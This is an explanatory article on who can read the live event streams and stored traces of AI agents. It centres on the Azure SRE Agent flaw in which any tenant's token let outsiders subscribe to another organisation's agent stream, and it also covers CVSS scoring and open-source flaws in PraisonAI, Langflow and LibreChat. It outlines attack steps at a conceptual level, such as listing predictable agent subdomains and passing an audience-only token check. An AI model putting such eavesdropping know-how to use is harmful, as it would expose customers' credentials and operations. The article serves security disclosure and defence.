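# Who can watch an AI agent at work: access control for live agent activity and logs

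## What does a running AI agent send out, and who is meant to read it?

An AI agent is software in which a language model, a program that produces text, chooses and carries out actions step by step using tools. The tools are other programs, such as a search engine, a database or a server's command line. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and investigate failures in their own systems. As an agent works, it sends out a series of short messages about what it is doing, called its event stream. The stream can contain the user's instruction, the model's reasoning, the commands the agent runs and their output, which sometimes includes a password. Access control for agent activity means deciding who may read these messages, whether live or later from storage.

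Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft product that investigates outages for customers of its Azure cloud, gives an idea of how much an agent can see. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running.) According to Microsoft's *Diagnose with Azure Observability*, the agent searches a customer's logs, maps how the customer's systems depend on each other, reads their settings and, with approval, changes those settings. In March sanchitmehta (2026), a Microsoft employee posting under that name, wrote that the agent runs tens of thousands of investigations a week. The product also has an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, titled *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026).

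### The loop and its events

Agents of this kind all run the same basic loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent first combines the user's instruction with background material, such as a list of the available tools, into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a command to run and the folder to run it in. The agent carries out the call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. One instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Because each prompt normally contains all of the previous one, a single prompt from late in a run holds nearly everything that has happened in that run.

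Each pass through the loop produces events. For example, the *A2U API* (agent-to-user) of PraisonAI, a Python toolkit for building agents, lists six types. `agent.started` marks the start of a job and includes the agent's name. `agent.thinking` marks reasoning, and `agent.tool_call` marks a tool call and includes the tool's name and arguments. `agent.response` carries text for the user, `agent.completed` marks the end of the job, and `agent.error` marks a failure.

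This list has no event for the user's instruction or the tool's output, so a reader would see them only where the agent repeats them in later text. Other designs send more. PraisonAI's *Server*, a second page about the same feature, includes a separate event for a tool's result, as does AG-UI's *Events*, the reference for a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces. AG-UI's result event carries the tool's output, and its start event may carry the exact input that the agent received.

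Designs also differ in how much they send of the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out what to do. The sample thinking event in PraisonAI's reference contains only "Processing query...". Yet OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2911* (2026), an advisory about versions of this server that required no login, lists internal reasoning among the things outsiders could read, so how much the event reveals depends largely on what each developer puts into it. Codex is more guarded. The stream Bolin describes carries a summary of the reasoning, and the full reasoning passes through the user's machine only in encrypted form.

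Suppose an online grocer's checkout stops taking payments. At 2.14 a.m. the engineer on duty asks the agent to find out why, and the run produces one event of each of the six types.

| Event | Content | What an outsider would learn |
|---|---|---|
| `agent.started` | The agent "checkout-oncall" has begun work | The grocer uses an agent for checkout faults, and probably has one now |
| `agent.thinking` | Payments have failed since the 1.50 release; check whether the orders database still accepts connections | What broke, when, and after which change |
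| `agent.tool_call` | A command that logs in to the orders database, with its internal address, an account name and a password | Where the database is and how to get into it |
| `agent.error` | The database refused the login: all 100 permitted connections are in use | How little traffic it takes to block the database |
| `agent.response` | The new release opens a connection for every order and never closes it; go back to the previous version | The cause, and a bug that anyone can trigger by placing orders |
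| `agent.completed` | Diagnosis finished; the duty manager has yet to approve the change | The shop is still down, and who has to act |

The password does the most obvious damage, but the plainer messages can also be useful to outsiders. A competitor or share trader would like to know about an outage early, and agents start responding early. In one Microsoft walk-through, Azure SRE Agent acknowledged a database alert one second after it fired. Another worked example from Microsoft is similarly detailed. It includes the full internal name of a customer's application, the text of a log search, and a setting that caps requests to a supplier at five a minute when the application was sending bursts of 40.

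### Who the stream is for

These streams are meant for people supervising the agent. A model can make a mistake at any step, and people want to catch it before it does damage, either by watching the work or by approving actions. *Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026) explains that before Codex runs certain commands, its server sends the user's program a request and pauses the work until it receives an answer of "allow" or "deny". The person answering needs to see the command and some reason for it. A vendor therefore cannot protect the stream just by removing everything sensitive, because that would often make it useless for supervision.

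Debugging also calls for detailed records. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026), a design for recording agents' runs, starts from the fact that a language-model agent does not behave identically every time. An engineer who reruns a failed job may see it succeed, and reading the source code does not show in advance what the agent will do. The engineer therefore has to rely on a record of the failed run, and a fuller record is more useful.

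A fairly wide range of people are meant to read an agent's output, including some who take no part in the investigation. The user who gave the instruction needs it, as do the colleagues who later take over the case. For Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* defines four roles, all of which can view the agent's conversations. A Standard User can also give the agent work, an Author can build custom agents, and only an Administrator can approve actions. A Reader can view everything the role allows but change nothing, and Microsoft recommends this role for auditors, compliance teams and "stakeholders who need visibility".

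The vendor can also receive an agent's events. In the web version of Codex, Chen explains, the agent runs in a container (a sealed-off software environment), and OpenAI's servers relay its events to the user's browser. The vendor's engineers may also need to see a customer's failed run to fix a bug. Software can also receive events. SoftBank's *Events / Streaming Guide* describes an agent platform that can deliver each event simultaneously to the user's screen, a database and an outside system such as a monitoring tool. Requiring a login to view the screen does not restrict access to the other two copies.

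### How the messages travel

A web page normally sends a request, receives a reply and closes the connection, which doesn't suit following a job that takes twenty minutes. Two standards keep the connection open. One is server-sent events, which WHATWG's *Server-sent events* defines for web browsers. The browser makes one ordinary request, and the server leaves its reply unfinished, adding a few lines of text whenever something happens. The lines can give the type of event, its content and an identifying number. Messages travel only from the server to the reader, so the grocer's engineer could watch the investigation this way but would have to send a new instruction in a separate request.

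*The WebSocket Protocol* (Fette and Melnikov, 2011) defines a connection over which either side can send messages after an opening handshake. When the grocer's agent asks permission to restore the old release, the manager's click on "approve" can travel back over the same connection.

A two-way connection can also serve as a command channel, through which a client gives instructions to a running agent. For example, the connection in OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, which does not depend on WebSocket, delivers events and also accepts a "steer" message that adds new input to work already in progress. Someone who gains access to such a connection may be able to direct the agent as well as watch it. A service that limits some people to watching must therefore also check what they send.

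### Live stream, replay and trace

A browser that loses a server-sent stream reconnects automatically. If the server numbers its events, the browser also reports the number of the last one it received, in the `Last-Event-ID` header, and the server can then resend whatever the browser missed. The server's developer decides how far back this resending, called a replay, can go. It can cover much more than a gap of a few seconds. AG-UI, for example, has a snapshot event that delivers the complete history of a conversation, partly for users who join late. If a service sent that snapshot to every new connection, an outsider who connected for one second at the end of the grocer's investigation would receive the whole history.

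The trace is the stored record of a run, which people keep for debugging, audit or evaluation. It can outlast the live stream by months and often contains more. AlSayyad and colleagues sort its contents into three "surfaces":

- The cognitive surface records exchanges with the model: prompts, answers, reasoning, plans and estimates of confidence. In the grocer's case it would hold the suspicion about the 1.50 release.
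- The operational surface records what the agent's own code did. Each call to one of its functions leaves an entry at the start and another at the end, with the arguments, the result and the time taken. The attempt to log in to the database would appear here.
- The contextual surface records contact with outside systems, such as web requests, database queries and file access. It would show the same login attempt from the network's side, with the address the agent contacted.

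For web requests, the contextual surface includes the headers, where programs usually put their credentials. Codex, for example, uses a header to authenticate to OpenAI's servers, as Bolin mentions. A log of outgoing requests can therefore contain working keys even if the model never wrote one.

AgentTrace writes the cognitive and operational records to text files and sends the contextual ones to a telemetry server, a type of system engineers use to monitor the speed and health of their software. If the operator switches on full export, the agent's reasoning goes to that server as well. In a company where every developer can open the performance dashboards, they could then all read that reasoning. AlSayyad and colleagues specify in some detail how to capture, format and export records, but they set no rule about who may read them.

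### Tokens, audiences and tenants

When a server receives a request to open a stream, it has to authenticate the caller, which means establishing who they are, and then authorise the request, which means deciding whether that caller may open the stream. Microsoft likewise separates proving "that you are who you say you are" from the later step of getting permission to do something. The grocer's night engineer and a cashier at the same company can both authenticate with their staff accounts, but only the engineer should be authorised to open the outage investigation.

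On most cloud services, the caller presents a signed credential called an access token. When the engineer signs in, the identity service issues a token to the engineer's browser, which attaches it to the request for the stream. The server checks the signature to confirm that the token came from the identity service and that nobody has altered it. A thief can use a stolen token only until it expires, and Microsoft's tokens normally last between 60 and 90 minutes.

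The token contains statements called claims, and the audience claim names the service the token is valid for. If the engineer's browser also holds a token for the company calendar, the agent's server must refuse that token, even if its signature is genuine. Microsoft describes accepting another service's token as a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program ends up using its powers for the wrong party.

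A tenant is one customer organisation's separate space inside a shared cloud service. If the grocer and a rival both rent the same agent service, an employee of the rival can sign in and obtain a token with a valid signature and the correct audience. The server therefore also has to compare another claim in the token, the tenant's identifier, with the tenant that owns the data. Microsoft's guidance is to "never allow data in one tenant to be accessed from another tenant."

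The comparison keeps out the rival but still lets in the cashier. It may also let in other software. Microsoft warns that a service that checks little more than the tenant can end up admitting every program with an account there. The server also has to check the individual caller and the application making the request on the caller's behalf. Azure SRE Agent's roles provide part of this check. According to Microsoft, even someone who owns the company's whole Azure subscription can't use the agent without one of the agent's own roles. But those roles apply to the whole agent, so if the grocer used one agent for both checkout faults and a confidential fraud inquiry, an auditor with the Reader role on it could view both.

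## How could strangers watch Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent at work?

During the trial period before Azure SRE Agent's general release, anyone with an account at any organisation that used Microsoft's identity service could connect to another organisation's agent and read its work as it happened. Microsoft's documentation already described the view-only Reader role, but the connection that carried the agent's live event stream did not check for this role or any other. Yanir Tsarimi, a researcher at the security company Enclave, found the flaw. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and listed it as CVE-2026-32173.

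### What the agent can reach

Each agent has a managed identity, an account that Azure creates for a piece of software so that it can sign in without a stored password. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* explains that the customer chooses which groups of servers, databases and other resources this identity covers, and at which of two levels. The lower level lets the agent view the resources, search their logs and read their performance data. The higher level also lets it change the resources. When the agent lacks permission for an operation, an Administrator can let it use the Administrator's permissions for that operation only. An agent can do nothing if its owner has assigned it no resources, so how much an agent could leak depended partly on its owner's choices.

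According to Microsoft's *Overview of Azure SRE Agent*, the agent can manage every Azure service through Azure's command-line tool and programming interfaces. It also connects to GitHub and Azure DevOps, where companies keep source code, and to PagerDuty and ServiceNow, which track incidents. When the product became generally available on 10 March 2026, Microsoft announced that the agent now started work with the customer's code and operational context already loaded, instead of fetching them on demand. By then, hundreds of customers had used the preview, and Microsoft was running more than 1,300 agents on its own services.

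All this is useful to an eavesdropper even if the agent has only read access, because anything the agent reads can appear in its stream. For example, a read-only agent at the online grocer could print the orders database's settings, even though it could not restart the database.

### How the connection admitted outsiders

People watching the agent received its events over a WebSocket connection from a hub, a server component that passes messages to the programs connected to it. CVE's record names this hub as the affected component. It ran on SignalR, Microsoft's toolkit for live messaging. CSO's *Azure SRE Agent flaw lets outsiders silently eavesdrop on enterprise cloud operations* (2026) reports Tsarimi's account of what happened when an outsider connected:

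1. The hub required an access token from Entra ID, the Microsoft service that holds organisations' staff accounts and issues tokens for them. Every application that relies on Entra ID has an entry there, called an app registration, which sets whose accounts may obtain tokens for it. The agent's entry was multi-tenant, so it accepted accounts from any tenant.
2. An outsider could therefore sign in with an ordinary account from an unrelated company and receive a genuine token for the agent service.
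3. The outsider also needed the web address of the target's agent. Each agent had its own subdomain, and Enclave found that these were predictable and that an attacker could list them.
4. The hub checked that the token was valid and that its audience claim named the right service. It did not check whether the caller belonged to the tenant that owned the agent, had a role on the agent or had permission to use it.
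5. Once the outsider was connected, the hub sent over every event, because it sent all events to all connected clients without regard to who they were.

The multi-tenant registration was not necessarily a mistake, because Azure SRE Agent's customers have engineers who sign in from their own tenants, and a registration restricted to Microsoft's tenant would have locked them out. But with a multi-tenant registration, Entra ID authenticates users from any tenant, so the application's own code has to work out which users belong where. Microsoft's guidance requires applications to check the tenant and the caller as well as the audience, but in Tsarimi's account the hub checked only the audience.

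The broadcast in the fifth step was a separate fault. If Microsoft had added only a tenant comparison, the hub would still have sent every event from the outage investigation to any of the grocer's cashiers who connected. SignalR can also send a message to one user or a named group, so Microsoft did not have to broadcast the events.

Limits on what the agent could do did not stop strangers from watching it. Even if a customer had required human approval for every change, the listener would have read the approval requests. The attack involved no stolen password and no attempt to trick the language model.

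### What a listener received

The exposed events included users' prompts, the agent's answers, its reasoning traces, and every command with its full arguments and output. Enclave used about 15 lines of Python to connect to an agent in its own test environment. When the agent carried out a routine task, its output included deployment credentials for live web applications. Anyone with such credentials can publish new code to the application, so someone who could only read the stream might have gained the ability to alter a customer's website.

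The test shows what a listener could have obtained from a real customer, but it isn't evidence that any customer lost anything. It is also unknown how often credentials appeared in ordinary use, which would depend on what people asked their agents to do and which commands the agents ran.

Alexander Hagenah, a security researcher and executive director at the Swiss financial infrastructure company SIX Group, told CSO how the flaw differed from an ordinary fault in an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a service. An ordinary fault is usually confined to one address, one set of data or one permission check, he said, but an operations agent brings together logs, source code, the state of the infrastructure, details of incidents and sometimes credentials. He said reading its stream can be like "watching a privileged operator think out loud".

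Hagenah added that the exposure did not automatically mean that an attacker had taken over the customer's systems. The listener could not make the agent do anything through this flaw, and a leaked password works only if the attacker can reach the system it opens. The exposure mostly saves the attacker work. People who break into a company's network usually spend a long time learning which systems exist, how they connect and where they are weak, and the agent may already have gathered that information.

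### Did anyone else listen?

CVE's record shows that Microsoft reserved the number for this flaw on 10 March 2026, the day of general release. Microsoft may not have known of the flaw then, because organisations can reserve numbers before assigning them to particular flaws. By the time Microsoft published its advisory on 2 April, it had fully fixed the problem on its own servers, and customers had nothing to install. Enclave published its account on 20 April, according to PointGuard AI's *A Token Gap Let Outsiders Eavesdrop on Azure's SRE Agent* (2026), and CSO reported on it the next day. Microsoft did not immediately answer CSO's request for comment.

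The advisory gives no date for the flaw's first appearance or its fix, so the length of the exposure is unclear. Enclave advised organisations that used the preview to treat that whole period as potentially exposed and to review any credentials that passed through the agent.

Microsoft's advisory includes the entry "Exploited:No". Tsarimi wrote that the affected organisations "had no way to detect it", and could not investigate afterwards or work out what an outsider had seen. Both statements can be true, because Microsoft may have had records that its customers lacked. A listener connected to Microsoft's hub and left nothing in the customer's logs, but Microsoft may have kept a list of connections to the hub. If that list included the tenant from each token, Microsoft could have looked for callers whose tenant did not match that of the agent's owner. The advisory does not say whether Microsoft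 kept such a list or searched it.

Without that explanation, the entry supports only the claim that Microsoft knew of no attack. On 3 April, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also marked exploitation as "none" in its addition to the CVE record. But that category means only that no one has reported an attack or published a method, and Enclave had not yet published its findings. CISA also recorded that an attacker could automate the attack, which fits Enclave's finding that the agents' addresses were easy to list.

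The flaw was not public before the fix, so an attacker would have had to find it independently, which makes it less likely that anyone was listening. But researchers had described the same kind of error in other Microsoft applications in 2023 and 2025, and anyone repeating their searches on a new Microsoft product might have found it. A customer that put secrets through the agent during the preview has good reason to follow Enclave's advice, since replacing a password is easy and no one has published evidence that would rule out that someone was listening.

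### Why the label matters

Microsoft filed the flaw as "improper authentication" (CWE-287 in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses), which covers products that do not adequately prove a caller's claimed identity. But the hub could establish an outsider's identity. If an employee of the grocer's rival connected, the token correctly identified that employee and the rival's tenant. The hub failed to check whether that person was allowed to watch the agent, which is a matter of authorisation.

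The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds its own analysis to CVE records. Its entry *CVE-2026-32173* keeps Microsoft's label and adds a more accurate one, CWE-863 ("incorrect authorization"), for products that check a caller's permission incorrectly.

Microsoft's label is partly defensible, because many developers treat checking which tenant issued a token as part of validating it, and so as part of authentication. On that view, the hub accepted identities from organisations that should not have been able to vouch for anyone. But the argument covers only the tenant check, not the choice of which of the grocer's own staff may watch.

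The choice of label affects what developers check. A developer who reads "improper authentication" might check that a service requires a login and verifies the token's signature, but the hub already did both. Requiring a second factor at login would not have helped either, since the outsider could supply one for their own account. The label can also mislead people about what happened. CSO's article first describes access "without valid credentials", but later says the outsider presented a valid token. Hagenah told CSO that a valid token should not be enough, and that the service must also check whether the caller may access the specific agent and stream.

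### Why one flaw has two scores

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 8.6 out of 10, and the National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, both using version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, from FIRST, an international association of security response teams, explains that the base score reflects a flaw's lasting characteristics and assumes a "reasonable worst case", so it does not depend on whether an attack took place.

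The two organisations agreed on every input except scope. Scope is "changed" if a flaw in one component affects resources that a different security authority controls, and "unchanged" if the damage stays within the component's own domain.

The calculation in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* has two parts. Exploitability measures how easy the attack is. It multiplies a constant by values for an attack over the network (0.85), low complexity (0.77), no privileges required (0.85) and no action needed from a victim (0.85):

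8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

Impact measures the damage. The flaw had a high effect on confidentiality, which counts as 0.56, and none on the integrity or availability of systems, which count as 0:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) = 0.56

From here the formula depends on scope.

| Step | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595 | 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 3.993 |
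| Impact plus exploitability | 7.482 | 7.880 |
| Multiplier for changed scope | None | 7.880 × 1.08 = 8.510 |
| Score, always rounded up to one decimal place | 7.5 | 8.6 |

Changed scope seems the better description. The faulty hub belonged to Microsoft, but its messages could contain passwords and settings from customers' systems, and the customers control who has access to those systems. One argument for unchanged scope is that the listener read only the hub's own messages and would have needed a further step to enter any other system.

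Microsoft's choice of "no privileges required" is also debatable, because the outsider needed an account somewhere. The choice is reasonable if an account at an unrelated company counts as no privilege. If Microsoft had counted the account as a low privilege, the same formula would have given a score of 7.7.

Microsoft's advisory also lists a "temporal" score of 7.5, which is the 8.6 reduced because a fix existed and no one had demonstrated attack code. It matches the database's figure by coincidence. The advisory also rates the flaw "Critical" on Microsoft's own severity scale, while 8.6 is only "High" in CVSS.

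### The same mistake in 2023 and 2025

The cloud security company Wiz described an earlier version of the error in March 2023, when Entra ID was still called Azure Active Directory. Wiz's *BingBang* concerns applications on two Azure hosting services that let a developer add a login page by clicking a button. The button added a check that each token was valid, but developers still had to specify which users should get in, and many did not realise this. Wiz scanned the internet for multi-tenant applications on these services and found that about 25% let in outsiders. TechTarget put the number at about 1,300 applications from more than 500 organisations.

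One of them was Microsoft's own Bing Trivia, an internal tool that controlled some of the content on the search engine Bing. Wiz created a user in its own tenant and signed in to the tool. The researchers replaced the film *Dune* with *Hackers* in the results for "best soundtracks", and the change appeared on Bing immediately. They also used a test account to show that an attacker could have planted code on Bing to steal visitors' Office 365 emails and documents. Microsoft began fixing Bing on the day Wiz reported the problem and later paid Wiz $40,000.

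Microsoft's response, *Guidance on potential misconfiguration of authorization of multi-tenant applications* (2023), uses the word that the company left out of its 2026 label. It describes some applications that should never have been multi-tenant and others that needed to be but did not check authorisation correctly. Azure SRE Agent probably belongs in the second group. Microsoft also said it had confirmed that no unintended access had occurred, a fuller statement than "Exploited:No". According to Wiz, Microsoft acknowledged that Azure Active Directory's logs could not show past misuse, so other affected organisations had to search their own applications' logs for suspicious logins.

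Microsoft then changed the identity service so that a tenant no longer issued tokens to clients not registered there. This stopped the method Wiz had used, but developers still had to add the missing checks to their applications, as Microsoft told them at the time.

Vaisha Bernard of the Dutch security company Eye Security later found Microsoft applications that did not check which tenant had issued a token. *Consent & Compromise* (Bernard, 2025) describes how an outsider could get into them with a token from the outsider's own tenant, even though the token named that tenant. Bernard searched more than 100,000 Microsoft web addresses and found 1,406 applications that used Entra ID for login, of which 176 were multi-tenant. Twenty-two internal applications exposed data. One was a portal for Microsoft's engineers, where a search for "password" returned 13,252 results. Another let Bernard run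 code on systems used to build Windows.

Bernard blames the error on a division of labour in which one team writes an application, another registers it in Entra ID, and each believes it has done its part correctly. Most of the developers had set their login pages to send visitors to Microsoft's own tenant, as if the application were single-tenant, but that setting operates in the visitor's browser, where the visitor can change it. Microsoft fixed nearly all of these applications within about two months of the reports, most of which arrived in January 2025. Bernard also found the error at 2% of Eye Security's own clients.

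Microsoft therefore had two public warnings before Azure SRE Agent's general release. The earlier cases mostly exposed Microsoft's internal tools, whereas this case exposed the work of a product that customers had trusted with their systems.

### A second flaw, and how Microsoft separates customers now

On 6 August 2026 Microsoft disclosed another flaw in the same product, CVE-2026-62830. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) attributes it to missing authorisation, which allowed an authorised attacker to gain further privileges over a network. Unlike the listener in the spring, the attacker needed a low level of access to begin with, but could do much more. Microsoft rated the possible effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability as high. With changed scope, the formula gives a score of 9.89, which rounds up to 9.9.

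Microsoft's published description does not identify the operation that lacked a check or connect the flaw to the event stream. Callahan (2026), in *CVSS 9.9 Flaw in Azure SRE Agent Breaks OBO Flow*, reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. Callahan also attributes the flaw to the process the agent uses to borrow an Administrator's permissions, but Microsoft's description does not mention that process, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

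According to Microsoft's current documentation, agents and customers share "no data, compute, or credentials". Each agent runs its tools in its own small virtual machine and has its own file storage, managed identity and proxy program, which checks the agent's outgoing connections. Each customer has a separate database for conversations.

These measures address dangers other than the one Tsarimi found. Separate databases would not have kept out the listener, who received messages directly from the hub without querying a database. Microsoft's documentation does not list the hub among the separated layers or specify who may subscribe to the live stream. The records it lists for customers cover conversations, the agent's outgoing calls, errors and events such as incidents, but not who connected to watch. Microsoft states on another page that Azure's servers always enforce users' roles, whatever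 the buttons on the screen appear to allow. If that now applies to the hub, an outsider's connection should fail.

Microsoft has also tried to keep credentials away from the agent. A separate service now holds them and issues a short-lived token for each tool call, which Microsoft's documentation says makes credential theft "structurally impossible". This protects the credentials the agent uses to sign in to other systems, but not passwords it finds in logs or settings files. Sanchit Mehta of Microsoft acknowledged in August 2026 that commands can still return secrets as ordinary data. At that time, Microsoft was only testing internally a system to remove secrets from the output before it reaches the model.

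The agent can now also investigate systems outside Azure. Microsoft's *azure sre agent*, a page of announcements that includes those from its November 2026 Ignite conference, describes previews of connections to Amazon's and Google's clouds. If a customer turns them on, what the agent finds there can appear in the same stream.

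## Which access checks go missing on agent streams?

Azure SRE Agent's hub failed to check the caller's tenant, but other products have exposed agents' work because they lacked more basic checks. Before a server sends out an agent's events, it should confirm that the caller has logged in, has a role that permits access, and either owns the stream or has had it shared with them by its owner. It must then send the events to the right connection. Between June 2025 and June 2026, companies and researchers disclosed failures at each of these steps.

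Most of the products involved are open source. PraisonAI is the Python toolkit whose six event types appear in the grocer's example. Langflow is a tool for building and running agents and automated workflows, and LibreChat is a chat application modelled on ChatGPT. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, and its TypeScript SDK is a code library for building such connections. Asana, which sells project management software, runs an MCP server so that customers can connect their AI tools to their Asana data.

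The table sorts the flaws by the missing check. An endpoint is a web address at which a server accepts one kind of request.

| Product and flaw | Missing check | What someone could read | Score | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PraisonAI event server (CVE-2026-39889) | Login | Agents' answers, reasoning and tool calls, live | 7.5 | 4.5.115, incompletely |
| PraisonAI event server (CVE-2026-57146) | Login, unless the operator had set a token | The same | 7.5 | 4.6.61 |
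| Langflow monitor, three endpoints (CVE-2026-21445) | Login | Stored conversations and transaction histories | 8.8 (CVSS 4.0) | 1.7.1 |
| Langflow logs (CVE-2026-5025) | Role | The whole application's log, including live | 6.5 | No fix in the advisory |
| LibreChat chat stream (CVE-2026-31950) | Ownership | Another user's chat and tool calls, live | 5.3 | 0.8.2 |
| Langflow monitor, seven endpoints (CVE-2026-33760) | Ownership | Other users' prompts, answers and build data | 8.8 | 1.9.0 |
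| MCP TypeScript SDK (CVE-2026-25536) | Delivery to the right client | Replies meant for another client | 7.1 | 1.26.0 |
| Asana's MCP server | Not disclosed | Other organisations' tasks, comments and files | None | June 2025 |

All the scores use CVSS 3.1 except the one marked. Version 4.0 calculates severity differently, so the two scores of 8.8 are not equivalent.

Public catalogues label these flaws differently. PraisonAI's original flaw is labelled "exposure of sensitive information", which describes the result but not the cause. NVD's *CVE-2026-31950* (2026) lists two labels for LibreChat's flaw. GitHub chose the general "improper access control", while NIST chose a narrower one for systems that let callers reach a record just by supplying its identifier. A developer who searched by label for missing ownership checks could easily overlook some.

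### Streams that required no login

In early April 2026, anyone who could reach a PraisonAI event server over the network could watch its agents. According to OSV's *GHSA-f292-66h9-fpmf* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, none of the server's five endpoints required a login. An outsider who asked to subscribe received a subscription number and the address of a live stream. Opening that address showed the agent's events as they happened, including its reasoning and the arguments of its tool calls. Another endpoint listed the available streams and event types, so an outsider needed almost no prior knowledge of the server.

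The server also had a health-check endpoint that gave the number of current subscriptions. At the grocer, a sudden rise at 2 a.m. would suggest that engineers had started watching an agent deal with a fault.

Two days after the flaw became public, CISA recorded no known attacks but judged that an attacker could automate the exploit (MITRE, *CVE-2026-39889*, 2026).

Langflow's January flaw affected only some of its "monitor" endpoints, which give access to stored records of earlier runs. Each endpoint needs its own line of code to require a login, and OSV's *GHSA-c5cp-vx83-jhqx* (2026) identifies three that lacked it. One returned stored messages, one returned the transaction history of a flow (Langflow's name for a workflow), and one deleted all the messages in a session. The first endpoint's filters were optional, so a request without them returned every user's conversations.

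Other endpoints in the same file did have the line requiring a login. Without logging in, an outsider could read all the messages in a session or delete the whole session, but could not list sessions or delete individual messages. These endpoints held traces, so an outsider could collect months of conversations at once.

### How PraisonAI's fix left the default open

PraisonAI's developers released version 4.5.115 to fix the April flaw. The new token check worked, but the documented command for starting the event server never set a token, and without one the server let everyone in. GitLab's *GHSA-jxcw-qp4h-6jfq* (2026) dates the report of this problem to 18 June, ten weeks after the original advisory.

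OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3515* (2026) describes an access check that looks for its token in an environment variable, a setting that a program picks up from the machine where it starts. If the variable is empty, the check approves the request, and a comment beside that line reads "auth disabled (development mode)". The start command accepted a network address and a port number but had no option for a token, so operators were protected only if they knew about the variable and had set it beforehand.

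The person who reported the problem tested the code with and without a token:

| Request from a caller with no token | Operator has set no token | Operator has set a token |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the server | Accepted | Refused |
| Subscribe to events | Accepted | Refused |

With a token set, the server also accepted both requests from a caller who presented the correct token, so the check worked whenever a token was set. The reporter tested this by calling the server's functions directly, without opening a network connection. The test shows how the code behaves, but not how many operators had exposed their agents.

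According to the report, an open default is not always a vulnerability in a local-only development mode, where nobody else can connect. But one option on the start command let other machines connect to the server, still without a token. PraisonAI's documentation also stated that its API servers listened only on their own machine by default and generated a token if the operator supplied none. An operator who had read this would have expected the event server to do the same.

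The version number was misleading too. The April advisory listed 4.5.115 as patched, so an operator who upgraded to it had good reason to think the flaw was fixed. A scanner that compares installed versions with published advisories would also have treated it as patched. OSV now lists 78 releases as affected, from 4.5.115 up to 4.6.60. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-61800* (2026), an entry in the security company's own database, lists affected versions only up to 4.6.58, the last version in the reporter's original suggestion. An operator running 4.6.60 who relied on that entry could again wrongly conclude that the server was safe.

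The report recommended that the server generate a token when the operator supplies none, and refuse outside connections unless authentication is on. It also recommended an automatic test to check that a stranger cannot subscribe under the default settings. That test would have caught the incomplete fix, which a test that set a token first would have missed.

Setting a token gives only coarse protection, because the server checks every caller against the same one. If the grocer's engineers and auditors all use it, the server cannot tell them apart, so it cannot give them access to different streams.

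### A login without a role check

Langflow's `/logs` endpoint returns lines from the application's log, and its `/logs-stream` endpoint sends them live. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-5025* (2026), both required a login but did not check whether the user was an administrator. Any logged-in user could therefore read the full log buffer, the set of log lines that the server keeps available for reading.

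It makes sense to restrict this endpoint by role, so that only the people who run the server have access. An ownership check would not have suited it because the log has no single owner. It covers the whole application and mixes entries from different users' work.

It is hard to judge how much this exposed, because neither MITRE's record nor *TRA-2026-24*, the advisory from Tenable, the security company that published the flaw, describes what the log contained. Other users could have read full prompts if a flow's developer had made it log them, but a log of start-up messages and timings would have been fairly harmless. The score of 6.5 is based on a high loss of confidentiality, in line with CVSS's practice of scoring the "reasonable worst case". Tenable's advisory lists "No known solution", so an operator who relied on it would have had to block the two addresses or restrict who could have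 an account.

### A login without an ownership check

An ownership check tests whether the requested stream or record belongs to the person asking for it. Security researchers call its absence an insecure direct object reference (IDOR) or broken object level authorisation (BOLA). A role check cannot replace it, because two ordinary users have the same role but should not read each other's conversations.

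LibreChat gives each live answer a stream ID and puts it in the web address. OSV's *CVE-2026-31950* (2026) explains that the server checked that the user was logged in but not that the stream belonged to them. Any logged-in user with another person's stream ID could watch that conversation live, including the agent's tool calls.

The feature lets people pick up an answer after losing their connection, or follow the same answer on a laptop and a phone. According to LibreChat's *Resumable Streams*, reconnecting replays the answer so far, so an intruder who connected halfway through would probably have received the beginning as well. The flaw affected only two release candidates (trial versions published before a final release), which probably limited how many people were at risk.

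Langflow's ownership flaw was broader. *PT-2026-50139* (Positive Technologies, 2026) describes tests on version 1.7.3 with a victim account and an attacker account. With an ordinary login, the attacker read the victim's prompts and the model's answers, rewrote a message, renamed one session and permanently deleted another. The researchers demonstrated the flaw on six of the seven affected endpoints and inferred it on the seventh, which shared the same cause. Because an attacker could alter the records, they were no longer a reliable account of what an agent had done.

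One endpoint in the same file, which lists messages, had the right check. Every Langflow message belongs to a flow, and every flow has an owner. The endpoint's database query returned only messages whose flow belonged to the caller. The other seven endpoints took an ID from the request and acted on whatever record it matched. OSV's *CVE-2026-33760* (2026) concludes that the correct pattern was "known but inconsistently applied".

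Two of the seven endpoints, for reading transactions and for deleting a session's messages, had already appeared in the January advisory as lacking a login. That advisory recommended adding the login line to all three of its endpoints and did not mention ownership. By version 1.7.3 the two endpoints required a login but still served any logged-in user, without checking ownership. The login kept strangers out only where the operator controlled registration, since on a server with open registration they could create an account. Langflow fixed the ownership flaw in version 1.9.0.

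### What a hard-to-guess address is worth

LibreChat's flaw has a CVSS score of 5.3 and Langflow's log flaw 6.5, although both let a logged-in user read information meant for others. The ratings differ only in attack complexity, which CVSS treats as high when an attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. The LibreChat attacker needed a valid stream ID, whereas Langflow's log was at the same address for everyone. CVSS weights low complexity at 0.77 and high complexity at 0.44.

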